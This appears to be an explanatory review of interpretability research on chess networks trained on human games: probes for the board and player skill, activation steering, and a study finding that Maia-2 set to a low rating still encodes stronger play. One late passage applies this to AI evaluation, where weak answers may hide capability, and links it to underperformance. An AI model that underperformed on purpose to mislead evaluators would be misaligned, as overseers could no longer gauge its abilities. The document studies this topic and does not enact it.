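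The form of the training target matters as well. The DeepMind researchers trained three small networks on 40 million examples each. Two learned Stockfish's evaluations, and the third learned only which move Stockfish preferred. The third was about 250 rating points weaker than the others. The researchers think this is because a single preferred move doesn't show how good the alternatives are. A model trained on human moves has the same limitation, and the move it learns from may also be a mistake.

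Maia-3 uses Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer architecture to predict human moves. They also trained a larger Chessformer, with 191 million parameters, to predict the moves that Leela chose with search. In a tournament between programs, this larger model was rated 2374 when it always played its most probable move, ahead of DeepMind's network at 2299. Maia-3 did not take part, so the comparison between the two Chessformer models is indirect. Together with DeepMind's result, it suggests that human-move models are limited mainly by being trained to predict human moves, not by the type of network.

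### Search and human moves since 2025

Search made Allie slightly more accurate at predicting human moves, but better networks have since surpassed that accuracy without search. Maia-3 matches 57.1% of moves without search on the positions where Allie matched 55.9% with it.

Search still adds a lot for the very best players. *Matilda* (2026) describes a model that has Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and learns to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For players rated above 3000, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it reduced the average loss by less than 1%. But the model had no Stockfish evaluations for blitz positions in that range, which made up nearly all of the test, so this result doesn't show that search is useless below 2800.

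An experiment isolated the effect of search by training two copies of the model on the same games by players rated above 2800 and giving only one copy Stockfish's evaluations. The copy without evaluations reduced the loss by about 0.5% compared with Maia-3, so extra games by strong players did little by themselves. The evaluations reduced the loss by a further 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The benefit was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the human played Stockfish's move instead.

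Some of these players may have been using an engine. At least 76% of the positions originally collected from accounts rated above 3000 came from declared programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged for violations. The model's training and test data exclude these positions, but some cheating may have gone undetected. A test in Go offers some reassurance, because search evidence reduced the prediction loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs were available. It reduced the loss by 2.2% for games from 2025, but did not help predict amateurs' moves.

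Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a network without adding search. They started from Leela's released Chessformer, which had learned to imitate search, and trained it further through self-play without search. This raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the correct move was its second choice. Training only on puzzles improved its tactics even more but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points, so puzzle scores are a doubtful guide to playing strength.

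## What probes find inside: the board and the players' strength

A network may have learned things that its moves do not show. Researchers look for these in its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. Most of this work on human games uses text models like the ChessFormers, which receive only a record of the moves.

### Why a text model has to track the board

After the text "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5", Black can play Nd4 only because a knight moved to c6 one move earlier and is still there. Late in a game, a text model has to work out where the pieces are from all the moves so far, or find some substitute for doing so.

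In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues tested how well a model of GPT-2's design tracks the board. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination square, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. They could then give the model a game followed by "f1", and its next token would be a destination for the piece on that square. If a bishop stands on f1 and the model predicts g1, it has the wrong kind of piece, since bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2 while a pawn of the same colour stands there, it has failed to track the pawn.

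| Training games | Legal destination for the piece the player moved | Legal destination for another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

All the test positions came from 51 to 100 moves into games that the model had not seen. The scores are lower for pieces the player did not move, probably because the training games contain few pointless moves. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the model to the 50 most recent tokens, its share of legal answers fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with the medium training set and from 97.7% to 95.8% with the large one. One would expect this drop if the model uses the early moves to locate pieces that have not moved since.

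A model could still produce legal moves by using many small rules of thumb instead of keeping a record of the whole board. Finding out which it does requires looking at its activations.

### Reading the board from the activations

Karvonen examined two text models trained on the same 16 million Lichess games. The larger, which resembles the ChessFormers, has 50 million parameters and 16 layers and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. The smaller has 25 million parameters and 8 layers and made legal moves 99.6% of the time.

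After each character of the game, every layer of these models holds 512 activations. A linear probe tries to read one fact from them, in this case what stands on a particular square:

P = softmax(A · W)

Here A is the list of 512 activations and W is a 512-by-13 matrix, which Karvonen trained while keeping the network's own weights fixed. The softmax function turns the 13 totals into probabilities that sum to 1, one for each possible state of a square, which can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Reading the whole board takes 64 probes, one per square. Karvonen trained them on 10,000 games that the model had not seen and tested them on another 10,000.

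A probe this simple only adds up weighted activations. The contents of the board are not a weighted sum of the characters in the text, so the probe can read them accurately only if the network has already done most of the computation that turns the text into a board position.

The probes work only if they classify the pieces in the same terms as the model. This idea came from work on *OthelloGPT*, a model trained on move records from Othello, a simpler board game. Linear probes at first seemed unable to read the board from it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the probes had been trained to detect black and white discs, while the model coded each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Chess models do the same, so a white knight on f3 is "mine" when White is to move and "yours" when Black is.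 The knight's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and changing either one flips the answer. A linear probe can't combine the two facts this way because it only computes a weighted sum. Karvonen therefore trained one set of 64 probes for White's turns and another for Black's.

The model probably learns this coding because it can then use the same computations for both players. Leela's developers built the same coding into their network's input, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

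The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. Karvonen also trained probes on a copy of the larger network with random weights, and they classified 74.7% correctly. A probe can do this without following the game by learning the usual contents of each square, because half the squares are empty at the start, more become empty later, and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. The 99.6% should therefore be compared with about 75%, which means one wrong square in every four boards compared with 16 on every board.

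The difference between trained and random weights is clearer for individual pieces. Karvonen scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed pieces and false sightings. For the opponent's bishops, the score was 0.48 with random weights and 0.996 after training. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) left out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares, the F1 score of probes on a chess model fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so these easy squares do not explain the high accuracy.

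### Deleting a piece from the internal board

A probe shows that the activations contain the board, but the network might not use this information to choose its moves. Karvonen tested this by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He then subtracted from the activations the direction that the probe for c2 associates with "my pawn":

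x′ = x − α · p

Here x is the activations, p is the probe's direction and α is the strength of the change. If the model relies on its internal board, it should play as if the pawn did not exist. Karvonen drew five moves per position at temperature 1 and checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the piece.

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
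|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 50 million parameters, piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 25 million parameters, unchanged | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 25 million parameters, piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unchanged models scored only about 41% on the altered board because they usually moved the missing piece. Deleting that piece from the activations raised the score to over 90%.

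The change did more than stop the model from moving that one piece. Most other moves are legal on both boards, so a high rate of legal moves on the altered board would not be enough to show this. But 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal on the altered board and only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only if the piece was gone. In Karvonen's example, the model moves its queen from d3 to c2, where the pawn still stands on the real board, as if that square were empty.

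After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn from the model's internal board, the probes' readings of the other pawns became less distinct, and about 8% of the model's moves were illegal even on the altered board. Legal moves rose to about 98% when he tried a range of strengths for the edit in each position and looked for one that worked. This figure is an upper limit because he chose the strength after seeing the result.

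The effect also depended on which layer was changed. In the smaller model, changing only the fifth of the eight layers gave 85.5% legal moves on the altered board, while changing only the last layer gave 42.5%, about the same as no change. The move is apparently already determined by the last layer, so the board still represented in the activations there no longer affects it.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, conclude that the board a probe reads from a chess model has little causal connection with the model's moves. They trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, some on Karvonen's 16 million games, and probed the last layer. They compared the change in that layer's activations that would improve the probe's board with the change that would improve the predicted move, and found the two directions almost at right angles.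 Karvonen's results agree for the last layer. His successful deletions were in earlier layers, which Balogh and Jelasity did not probe, and this difference may explain why the two studies conflict.

The main experiment shows that the models' grasp of the rules is incomplete. An opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a model trained on the Lichess games, it forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that started from openings in the training data. When games started with 20 random moves, it succeeded in 67% of them, and with 60 random moves, in 86%. On test games without this opponent, models trained on the larger collections made legal moves over 99.7% of the time. The models' board tracking therefore works well in the kinds of positions that people reach and much less reliably elsewhere.

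### Estimating how strong the players are

A text model needs to track the board to make legal moves. Knowing the players' strength helps it predict which legal move they will choose. As in the earlier example of the winning capture, a predictor that cannot tell strong players from weak ones can only predict an average of the two. Karvonen's models and the ChessFormers receive no ratings, but they can predict the next move better if they infer the players' strength from the earlier moves of the game.

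Karvonen first trained a probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so always guessing the middle of that range would seldom be far off. For a clearer test, he trained a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller. With random weights, the figures were 69.3% and 70.2%, presumably because the text alone gives some clues. Training therefore added about 20 percentage points.

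The probe read the players' strength best in the last layer, but the board was already clear at layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board and the plausible moves while it estimates the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move near the last layer.

If the model uses its estimate of the players' strength to choose moves, changing that estimate should change how well it plays. Karvonen averaged the activations across 2,000 games by strong players and across 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This gave a direction in the activations that points from weak play to strong play. He added or subtracted this direction at every step of a game while the models played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level. Some games began from the normal starting position, and others after 20 random moves.

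| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(A draw counts as half a win.)

By the Elo formula, adding the skill direction in games from the normal start raised the larger model's rating by only about 25 points, while subtracting it lowered the rating by nearly 500. Chance would not easily produce a 25-point gain over 5,000 games, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the gain may be slightly overstated. In games that began with random moves, adding the same direction raised the rating by about 230 points.

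Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like the work of terrible players, so the model predicts that terrible play will continue. When he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began this way, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This is weak evidence because the probe has only two classes, below 1550 and above 2050, and was trained on ordinary games, so it may put anything strange in the lower class. The increase in wins from steering is better evidence, because it shows that the model could play much better in these positions than it did by default. The random moves had suppressed latent skill, and steering restored much of it.

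Steering changes which players' moves the model predicts. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors from the predicted play, but the model would still be predicting the moves of weak players.

Steering did not make the model better than the people it learned from. Its 72.3% score against Stockfish's weakest level gives it a rating of about 1470 by Karvonen's estimate of that level, or at most about 1720 on the more generous Lichess scale. The players in its training games had an average rating of 1690, and some were above 2050. After random openings, the steered model did worse than the unsteered one from the normal start. Karvonen thinks steering gained little from the normal start because the model already plays below the average of its training games, which leaves little ability for steering to recover. A limit on what the network can learn, discussed earlier as a reason for ChessFormer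 1500's result, would also keep the gain small.

### Looking ahead without search

A network that tracks the board and estimates the players' level can still choose moves only by what the current position looks like. Strong players also calculate what happens next. There is good evidence that the chess network Leela does something similar in a single pass, but it learned from games it played against itself using search, rather than from human games.

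Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without its search program. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. To recognize that the sacrifice is good, a network should need some information about the rook's later move. Leela represents each square separately, so the researchers could look for this information in its representation of h4.

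They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they copied the position with one small change, such as a missing piece, that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced its activations on one square in one layer with those from the copy. In layer 10, doing this on the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent to the probability of the correct first move falling from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

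Jenner and colleagues also found one way this information reaches the first move. One attention head, a unit that passes information between squares, often links the destination of the follow-up move to that of the first move. In over 10% of the puzzles, cutting this single link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe modelled on this head predicted the destination of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

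*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles, counting each side's moves separately. Leela's activations contained information about the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. In 609 positions with two about equally good continuations, disrupting the later squares of one line often made Leela favour the other, which suggests that it considers both, but Cruz cannot rule out elaborate pattern matching. All these tests use selected tactical puzzles, so they do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

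Nobody appears to have run these tests on a network trained on human games. Such a network might well learn to look ahead, since strong players' moves depend on calculation. But Leela is trained to predict the result of a search, which rewards calculation in every position, while a human-move network must also predict the moves of people who did not calculate.

The nearest evidence comes from Maia-3. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed one attention head at a time from a version with 23 million parameters, 8 layers and 16 heads per layer. He did this at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed, which shows how deep the most important heads are. Between 700 and 2500, their average depth increased by 0.88 of a layer for knight forks that attack the king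 and queen at once, and by about half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

Maia-3 therefore makes more use of its later layers at a high rating, but the results give little sign that these layers look further ahead. The depth also increased for quiet moves and outright blunders. If the later layers were looking further ahead, the shifts would probably be largest in puzzles with longer solutions. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the solving move shifted by an extra 0.15 of a layer for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error.

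The changes in individual heads suggest a simpler account, in which the network recognizes forks by their geometry and gives this more weight when it predicts strong players. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and together they accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks. One of these later heads links squares a knight's move apart.

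Monroe and colleagues also found patterns in Maia-3's activations that correspond to forks and pins and are strongest on the squares involved, though they call this work preliminary. The finding shows that a network trained only to predict human moves represents tactics, but recognizing a tactic on the board does not require looking several moves ahead.

### What probes cannot show

An accurate probe does not prove that a network acts on the information the probe finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each of Leela's layers directly to the stage that picks the move, to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could read the follow-up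 move with up to 79% accuracy.

Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe moves, so they steered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. A network built to play as strongly as it can may therefore contain solutions that it does not play.

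A failed probe also proves little. Probes for black and white discs failed on the Othello model because they used the wrong categories, and a linear probe would also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

Experiments that change or remove parts of a network give stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Litman concluded, partly from such experiments, that one head in Maia-3 detects knight forks. In a later post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), he tested this conclusion on positions designed to challenge it and found that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

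A model can represent the board accurately and still play weakly, as Karvonen's models show. *Playing Dumb* reports a similar result for Maia-2 when only the rating setting changes. Probes for 172 chess concepts are about 96% accurate at every setting, although the model's moves are far worse at the lowest setting than at the highest.

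## Whether a model set to play weakly still holds stronger play

Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating condition, so a user can get stronger moves from it by raising the condition. It is harder to tell whether the network still holds the stronger play while the condition is low. Suppose the opponent attacks a knight, and Maia-2 moves it to safety at a condition of 2000 but plays elsewhere and loses it at 1100. At 1100, the network may not represent the threat, or it may still represent the threat but with less effect on its choice of move.

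Difan Jiao and three colleagues at the University of Toronto tested both explanations in *Playing Dumb*, published in November 2026. Under the encoding hypothesis, a low condition reduces the chess knowledge in the network's activations. Under the use hypothesis, which the paper calls "knowledge externalization", the knowledge stays but the condition changes how it affects the move.

### Positions where a blunder turns into the best move

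Jiao and colleagues took positions from Lichess games that came with Stockfish evaluations and ran Maia-2 on each at all 11 rating conditions, always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position if Maia-2's top move was wrong at the low conditions, changed to Stockfish's best move at some higher condition, and stayed the same at every condition above that. Of the 2.28 million positions that remained, they kept only the 1,147,280 where the move at the lowest condition was a blunder. They used 70% of these for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

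Positions of this kind are a minority. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they found that its top move changed once from wrong to best as its skill setting rose in about 22% of a general sample. If half of those changes start from a blunder, as in the newer data, the set represents about 11% of ordinary positions. It excludes positions that Maia-2 solves at every skill setting or at none.

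The selected positions are those in which the most common move among weak players is a mistake. At the lowest skill setting, the model's most probable move in these positions is always a blunder, so if the network still holds what it needs to find the right move, lowering the temperature would not bring out that latent skill.

### Probes for 172 chess concepts

To measure knowledge, the researchers chose 172 yes-or-no facts that a program can work out from the current board without looking ahead.

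| Kind of concept | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a square | 128 | The opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders |
| King and queen safety | 4 | The player to move can capture the opponent's queen |
| Forks and pins | 17 | An unpinned knight attacks two or more pieces worth more than it |
| Positional structure | 23 | The player to move has two bishops |

In 93.6% of the selected positions, at least one of the concepts is relevant to the blunder, meaning that the model fails to deal with it at low skill settings and handles it correctly at high ones.

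Maia-2 turns the board into eight feature maps and passes them through two attention blocks. After each block, Jiao and colleagues averaged the activations over the eight maps to get 1,024 numbers, and trained linear probes on them. They trained a separate probe for each concept, block and rating condition, 3,784 in all. For each concept they used up to 5,000 positions that had it and the same number that did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

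The probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For the average concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 conditions. Accuracy was as stable for forks and pins as for the control of squares.

Each condition had its own probes, so equal accuracy could still hide a change in how the network represents a concept. The researchers therefore applied every probe, without retraining it, to the activations from the other ten conditions. Average accuracy dropped by only about 0.4 points. The drop was largest between the two ends of the scale, where probes trained at the highest condition were right about 93% of the time at the lowest. The low condition shifts the activations a little, but a single set of probes works at nearly all conditions.

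### What the flat accuracy may owe to other causes

An accuracy of 96% needs a baseline, because probes can decode a good deal even from random features, as Belinkov noted in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). One baseline is a probe of a network with random weights, which Karvonen used. Another is the control task described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), in which a second probe is trained on randomly assigned labels and the real probe is judged by how far it beats the second. Jiao and colleagues report neither comparison.

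For the concepts about squares, a crude rule may come close to 96%. Every position with an under-defended piece on e5 has an opposing piece there, and most other positions probably don't, so a probe could score well by checking only whether the opponent has a piece on e5. If 15% of the negative cases had a well-defended piece on the square, this rule would score 92.5%. Three quarters of the 172 concepts have this form, so many of the probes may mostly detect where the pieces are, which a network has to represent at any rating to make legal moves. The objection applies less to the probes for forks and pins, whose accuracy was equally stable.

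Maia-2's design probably explains some of the stability too. This is an inference from the architecture, which the researchers did not test. The part of the network that reads the board, a stack of 12 convolutional blocks, never receives the rating. The rating enters only in the two attention blocks, and these add their results to what is already there. Leaving some rescaling aside, the averaged activations for a board B at condition e are

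z(B, e) = b(B) + s(B, e)

where b is what the board-reading part produced and s is what the attention blocks added. The b term is identical at every condition. If it already contains the 172 concepts in a form that a linear probe can read, the probes will find them at 1100 and at 2000 unless s happens to cancel them. Probing b alone for the same concepts would show how much it contributes.

Maia-3 would allow a sharper test. Monroe and colleagues attach both players' ratings to every square at the input, so every layer can work differently at different ratings, and the model may not process a fork the same way at 700 as at 2500. They do not report probing the model at different ratings. Litman found that some later heads matter far more for knight forks at high ratings, but it is unclear whether the network does some of that work at all at low ratings.

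Older probes of Maia-2 found one kind of knowledge that does vary with the rating the model is set to. In 2024, Tang and colleagues probed the model on 500,000 positions, before and after its attention blocks. After the blocks, the probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position better at high rating settings than at low ones. They recovered simpler facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, equally well at all settings. The evaluation was also harder to recover after the blocks than before them, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for the imperfections of human players.

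The 172 concepts include the simple facts that stayed flat in the 2024 analysis but omit the evaluation, which did not. The researchers left it out because they wanted labels that a program can compute without search. On the project's code page, Tang and colleagues state that the newer tools extend the 2024 analysis and do not reproduce all of it exactly. The encoding hypothesis may therefore be wrong about threats and forks but partly right about who stands better. Even the second part is uncertain, because the network also predicts the result of the game, and an advantage on Stockfish's scale has less effect on the result when both players are weak. Activations that track Stockfish less closely at 1100 may just be better suited to predicting results at that level.

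By contrast, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that when separate networks are trained to emulate players of different skill, many concepts become easier to decode as the emulated skill rises. Training favors keeping every concept when one network must serve all levels, but not when a network emulates only weak players.

Probe accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network plays. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a strong 270-million-parameter transformer for human concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's playing strength.

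### Retraining only the output layer

Activations may contain a concept in a form that the network cannot turn into a better move. To check this, Jiao and colleagues changed only the last layer of Maia-2, so the activations feeding into it, and anything a probe reads from them, stayed the same. This linear layer multiplies the final 1,024 activations by a table of weights to score each possible move. It holds about 1.9 million parameters, or 8.2% of the network's total. Maia-2 uses the same layer for every rating condition, and the layer does not receive the rating.

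The method has a precedent in image recognition. Kirichenko and Izmailov (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied classifiers that rely on misleading clues such as the background of a photograph. These networks had often learned the relevant features as well, and retraining the last layer on a few images without the misleading clue was enough to make the networks use them. But *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports cases in which the clue was so strong that retraining the last layer was not enough, possibly because earlier layers had lost some of the information. The method's success with Maia-2 was therefore not guaranteed.

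Jiao and colleagues retrained a separate copy of the layer for each concept. A position qualified for a concept if the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the move Maia-2 chose at its lowest condition was a blunder that didn't address it. Seventy-one concepts had at least the required 500 positions. Each copy was trained to produce the best move, which Maia-2 already found at its highest condition, from the activations at all 11 conditions.

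With the retrained layers, the share of best moves on test positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8% at rating conditions below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% at 1800–1999. The 14.4% averages two conditions. The result below 1100 is zero because of how the positions were selected, so accuracy at 1100–1199 must have been about 29%. At the conditions where the unchanged network had been wrong, its moves ignored the concept 93.7% of the time and lost 225 centipawns on average. With the retrained layers, these figures fell to 4.1% and 62 centipawns.

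A layer trained on low-condition activations could have learned something peculiar to those activations. The researchers therefore trained a second set of layers on activations from the highest condition only, then applied them at all the others. These layers found the best move 80.0% of the time below 1200, and their accuracy was at most 2.9 percentage points lower than the first set's in any rating band.

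A layer trained at 2000 also works at 1100, although Maia-2's original layer, which serves both ratings, blunders at 1100. The rating can affect the original layer's choice only through the activations, so they must shift enough to change which move scores highest, though the shift hardly disturbs the probes. A small shift can be enough. For example, the original layer might score a capture at 3.0 and a retreat at 2.8 when the rating is set to 2000, but score the capture at 2.6 and the retreat at 2.9 when it is set to 1100. The retreat now scores higher, although neither score has moved by more than 0.4. A retrained layer that adds a full point to the capture chooses it at both settings.

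The example also suggests that the 82.8% may be less impressive than it looks, because the selection of positions gives the retrained layer a strong hint. For the concept of an under-defended piece on e5, a position qualifies only if the best move deals with that piece, which normally means capturing it. A layer that learned little more than to favour captures on e5 would do very well on the test positions for that concept. It would still have to read from the activations which pieces can make the capture, but this requires only that the activations hold a good record of the board. Jiao and colleagues do not discuss this possibility or report how well such a rule would do.

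To check whether each layer had simply become a better player in general, the researchers applied it to the positions for all the other concepts. From the 1200–1399 band upward, the layers did worse on average in this test than the unchanged network. The researchers take this as evidence that each layer brings out knowledge of one concept, but the result would be equally expected if each layer had learned to favour one type of move.

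No single retrained layer made Maia-2 a stronger player at a low skill setting. The researchers do not report any games played with the retrained layers, and a game would contain many positions where capturing on e5 is possible but wrong. Training a layer on all kinds of positions at once, including those where the obvious response to a threat loses, would better test whether the activations at a low skill setting support stronger play in general.

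The small amount of training data does count in favour of the researchers' interpretation. A concept with only 500 qualifying positions leaves about 350 training positions, far too few to train 1.9 million weights to play chess. The layers process new positions using information that the frozen part of the network has already computed.

### Amplifying features inside the network

The other recovery test changes the activations and keeps every weight. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks activations down into parts. A single activation in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to find the one that stands for a fork. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a much longer dictionary. With x for the activations, h for the strengths of the features and x̂ for the reconstruction,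 the steps are

h = JumpReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d h + b_d

The JumpReLU function sets a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

so the reconstruction has to be accurate and use few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. The dictionary for Maia-2 had 16,384 features for 1,024 activations. Passing the activations through it and back left the network's moves and win predictions nearly the same.

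Jiao and colleagues looked for the features that best separated positions with a given concept from positions without it, following the method in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning*. They multiplied the strengths of up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20, converted the result back into activations, and let Maia-2 finish its computation in the second attention block. They used training positions to choose the number of features and the factor separately for each concept and condition. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features.

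| Rating condition | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

(The figures give the share of test positions in which Maia-2's top move was the best one, averaged over 71 concepts.)

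In one respect, amplifying features gives better evidence for the use hypothesis than retraining layers does. Multiplying a zero feature leaves it at zero, so amplification can only strengthen features that Maia-2 already computes when set to a low rating. Amplification nearly tripled the share of best moves below 1200, so the relevant features must often have been active there but too weak to decide the move.

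The random control is less informative than it looks because a sparse dictionary keeps most features at zero in any given position. If 100 of the 16,384 are active, 20 features picked at random include an active one only about 12% of the time, and otherwise multiplying them has no effect. The small gains in the control column may come mainly from sending the activations through the autoencoder and back. Picking random features from among the active ones would make a fairer comparison.

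Steering also changes the activations, so the researchers had to check that it had only strengthened the model's use of its knowledge, not added to that knowledge. They applied the old probes to the steered activations, and accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points on average. They call this practically unchanged because it falls within their margin of one point either way. But the standard deviation of accuracy across all 11 rating conditions was only 0.57 points, so by the study's own measure, steering made the concepts slightly clearer, and by more than changing the rating condition typically does.

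### Whose skill the tests recover

The best moves that the retrained layers learned were ones Maia-2 already played at its highest condition, because the selection excluded every position that this condition gets wrong. Those moves come from strong players in the training data, which included about 4.7 million games in which both sides were rated 2000 or higher. Maia-2 at a low condition can be made stronger than its rating condition, but the experiments do not make it stronger than its highest condition or the best players it learned from.

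Maia-2's hidden skill differs from the gain in the experiment with capped ratings. Maia-2 learned both strong and weak play and can switch between them. ChessFormer 1000 never saw a game by a player rated 2000, so any stronger play in it had to come from combining the moves of weak players. To look for hidden skill in a capped model, researchers would have to retrain its output layer on moves better than any it chooses at any temperature, then test it on positions of every kind.

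The concepts in the study also cover only the current position. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans and long-term judgments to future work because these have no simple yes-or-no label. That omission matters most for strong players, whose moves depend on calculation. A network set to play weakly may represent every attacked piece and still not work out what happens after the obvious defence.

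The researchers write that their evidence mainly supports the use hypothesis but does not show that this is the only way Maia-2 adapts to a rating. Retraining the output layer also doesn't show where in the network the adaptation happens. That layer was a convenient place to intervene because it receives no rating, so the change in play must begin in the attention blocks before it.

A simulated student is a program that answers as a learner would, so that teachers can try out questions or lessons. Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100 makes a beginner's mistakes, but its activations contain facts about the board that the beginner may have missed. A simulation can therefore match a student's errors and still be a bad model of what the student knows. A tutoring program, by contrast, should keep its expert knowledge while adapting its explanations to the learner.

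The paper also discusses testing AI systems, where an evaluator who sees only weak answers may underestimate what a model can do. Jiao and colleagues recommend varying the test conditions and trying small interventions to see whether the model performs better. They do not claim that language models adapt to a skill level as Maia-2 does, or that weak answers indicate deliberate concealment. Maia-2's rating conditions come from millions of games by players with measured ratings, whereas a prompt telling a language model to answer like a novice has no such data behind it. Researchers would therefore first have to establish that the model's answers match a novice's level, then measure its knowledge separately.

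## What carries over from chess to models trained on human text

Language models learn much as the ChessFormers did, by predicting the next token in human records. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, argues that predicting people can take more ability than any of them has, so a model trained this way need not be limited to the ability of the people who wrote the text. Several steps of his argument can be tested in chess.

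### Why predicting people could take more ability than they have

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that some text is easy to write but hard to predict. For example, a web page might list products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model predicting the text in order has to factor the product, which is practically impossible for large enough numbers. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper can report what an experiment showed, while a model has to predict the results without observing the experiment.

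Yudkowsky similarly argues that people make errors without trying, while a model has to predict which errors they will make. An actress who plays an error-prone person need not be as error-prone as the character. People also spend hours or days on text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if such models came to think like humans.

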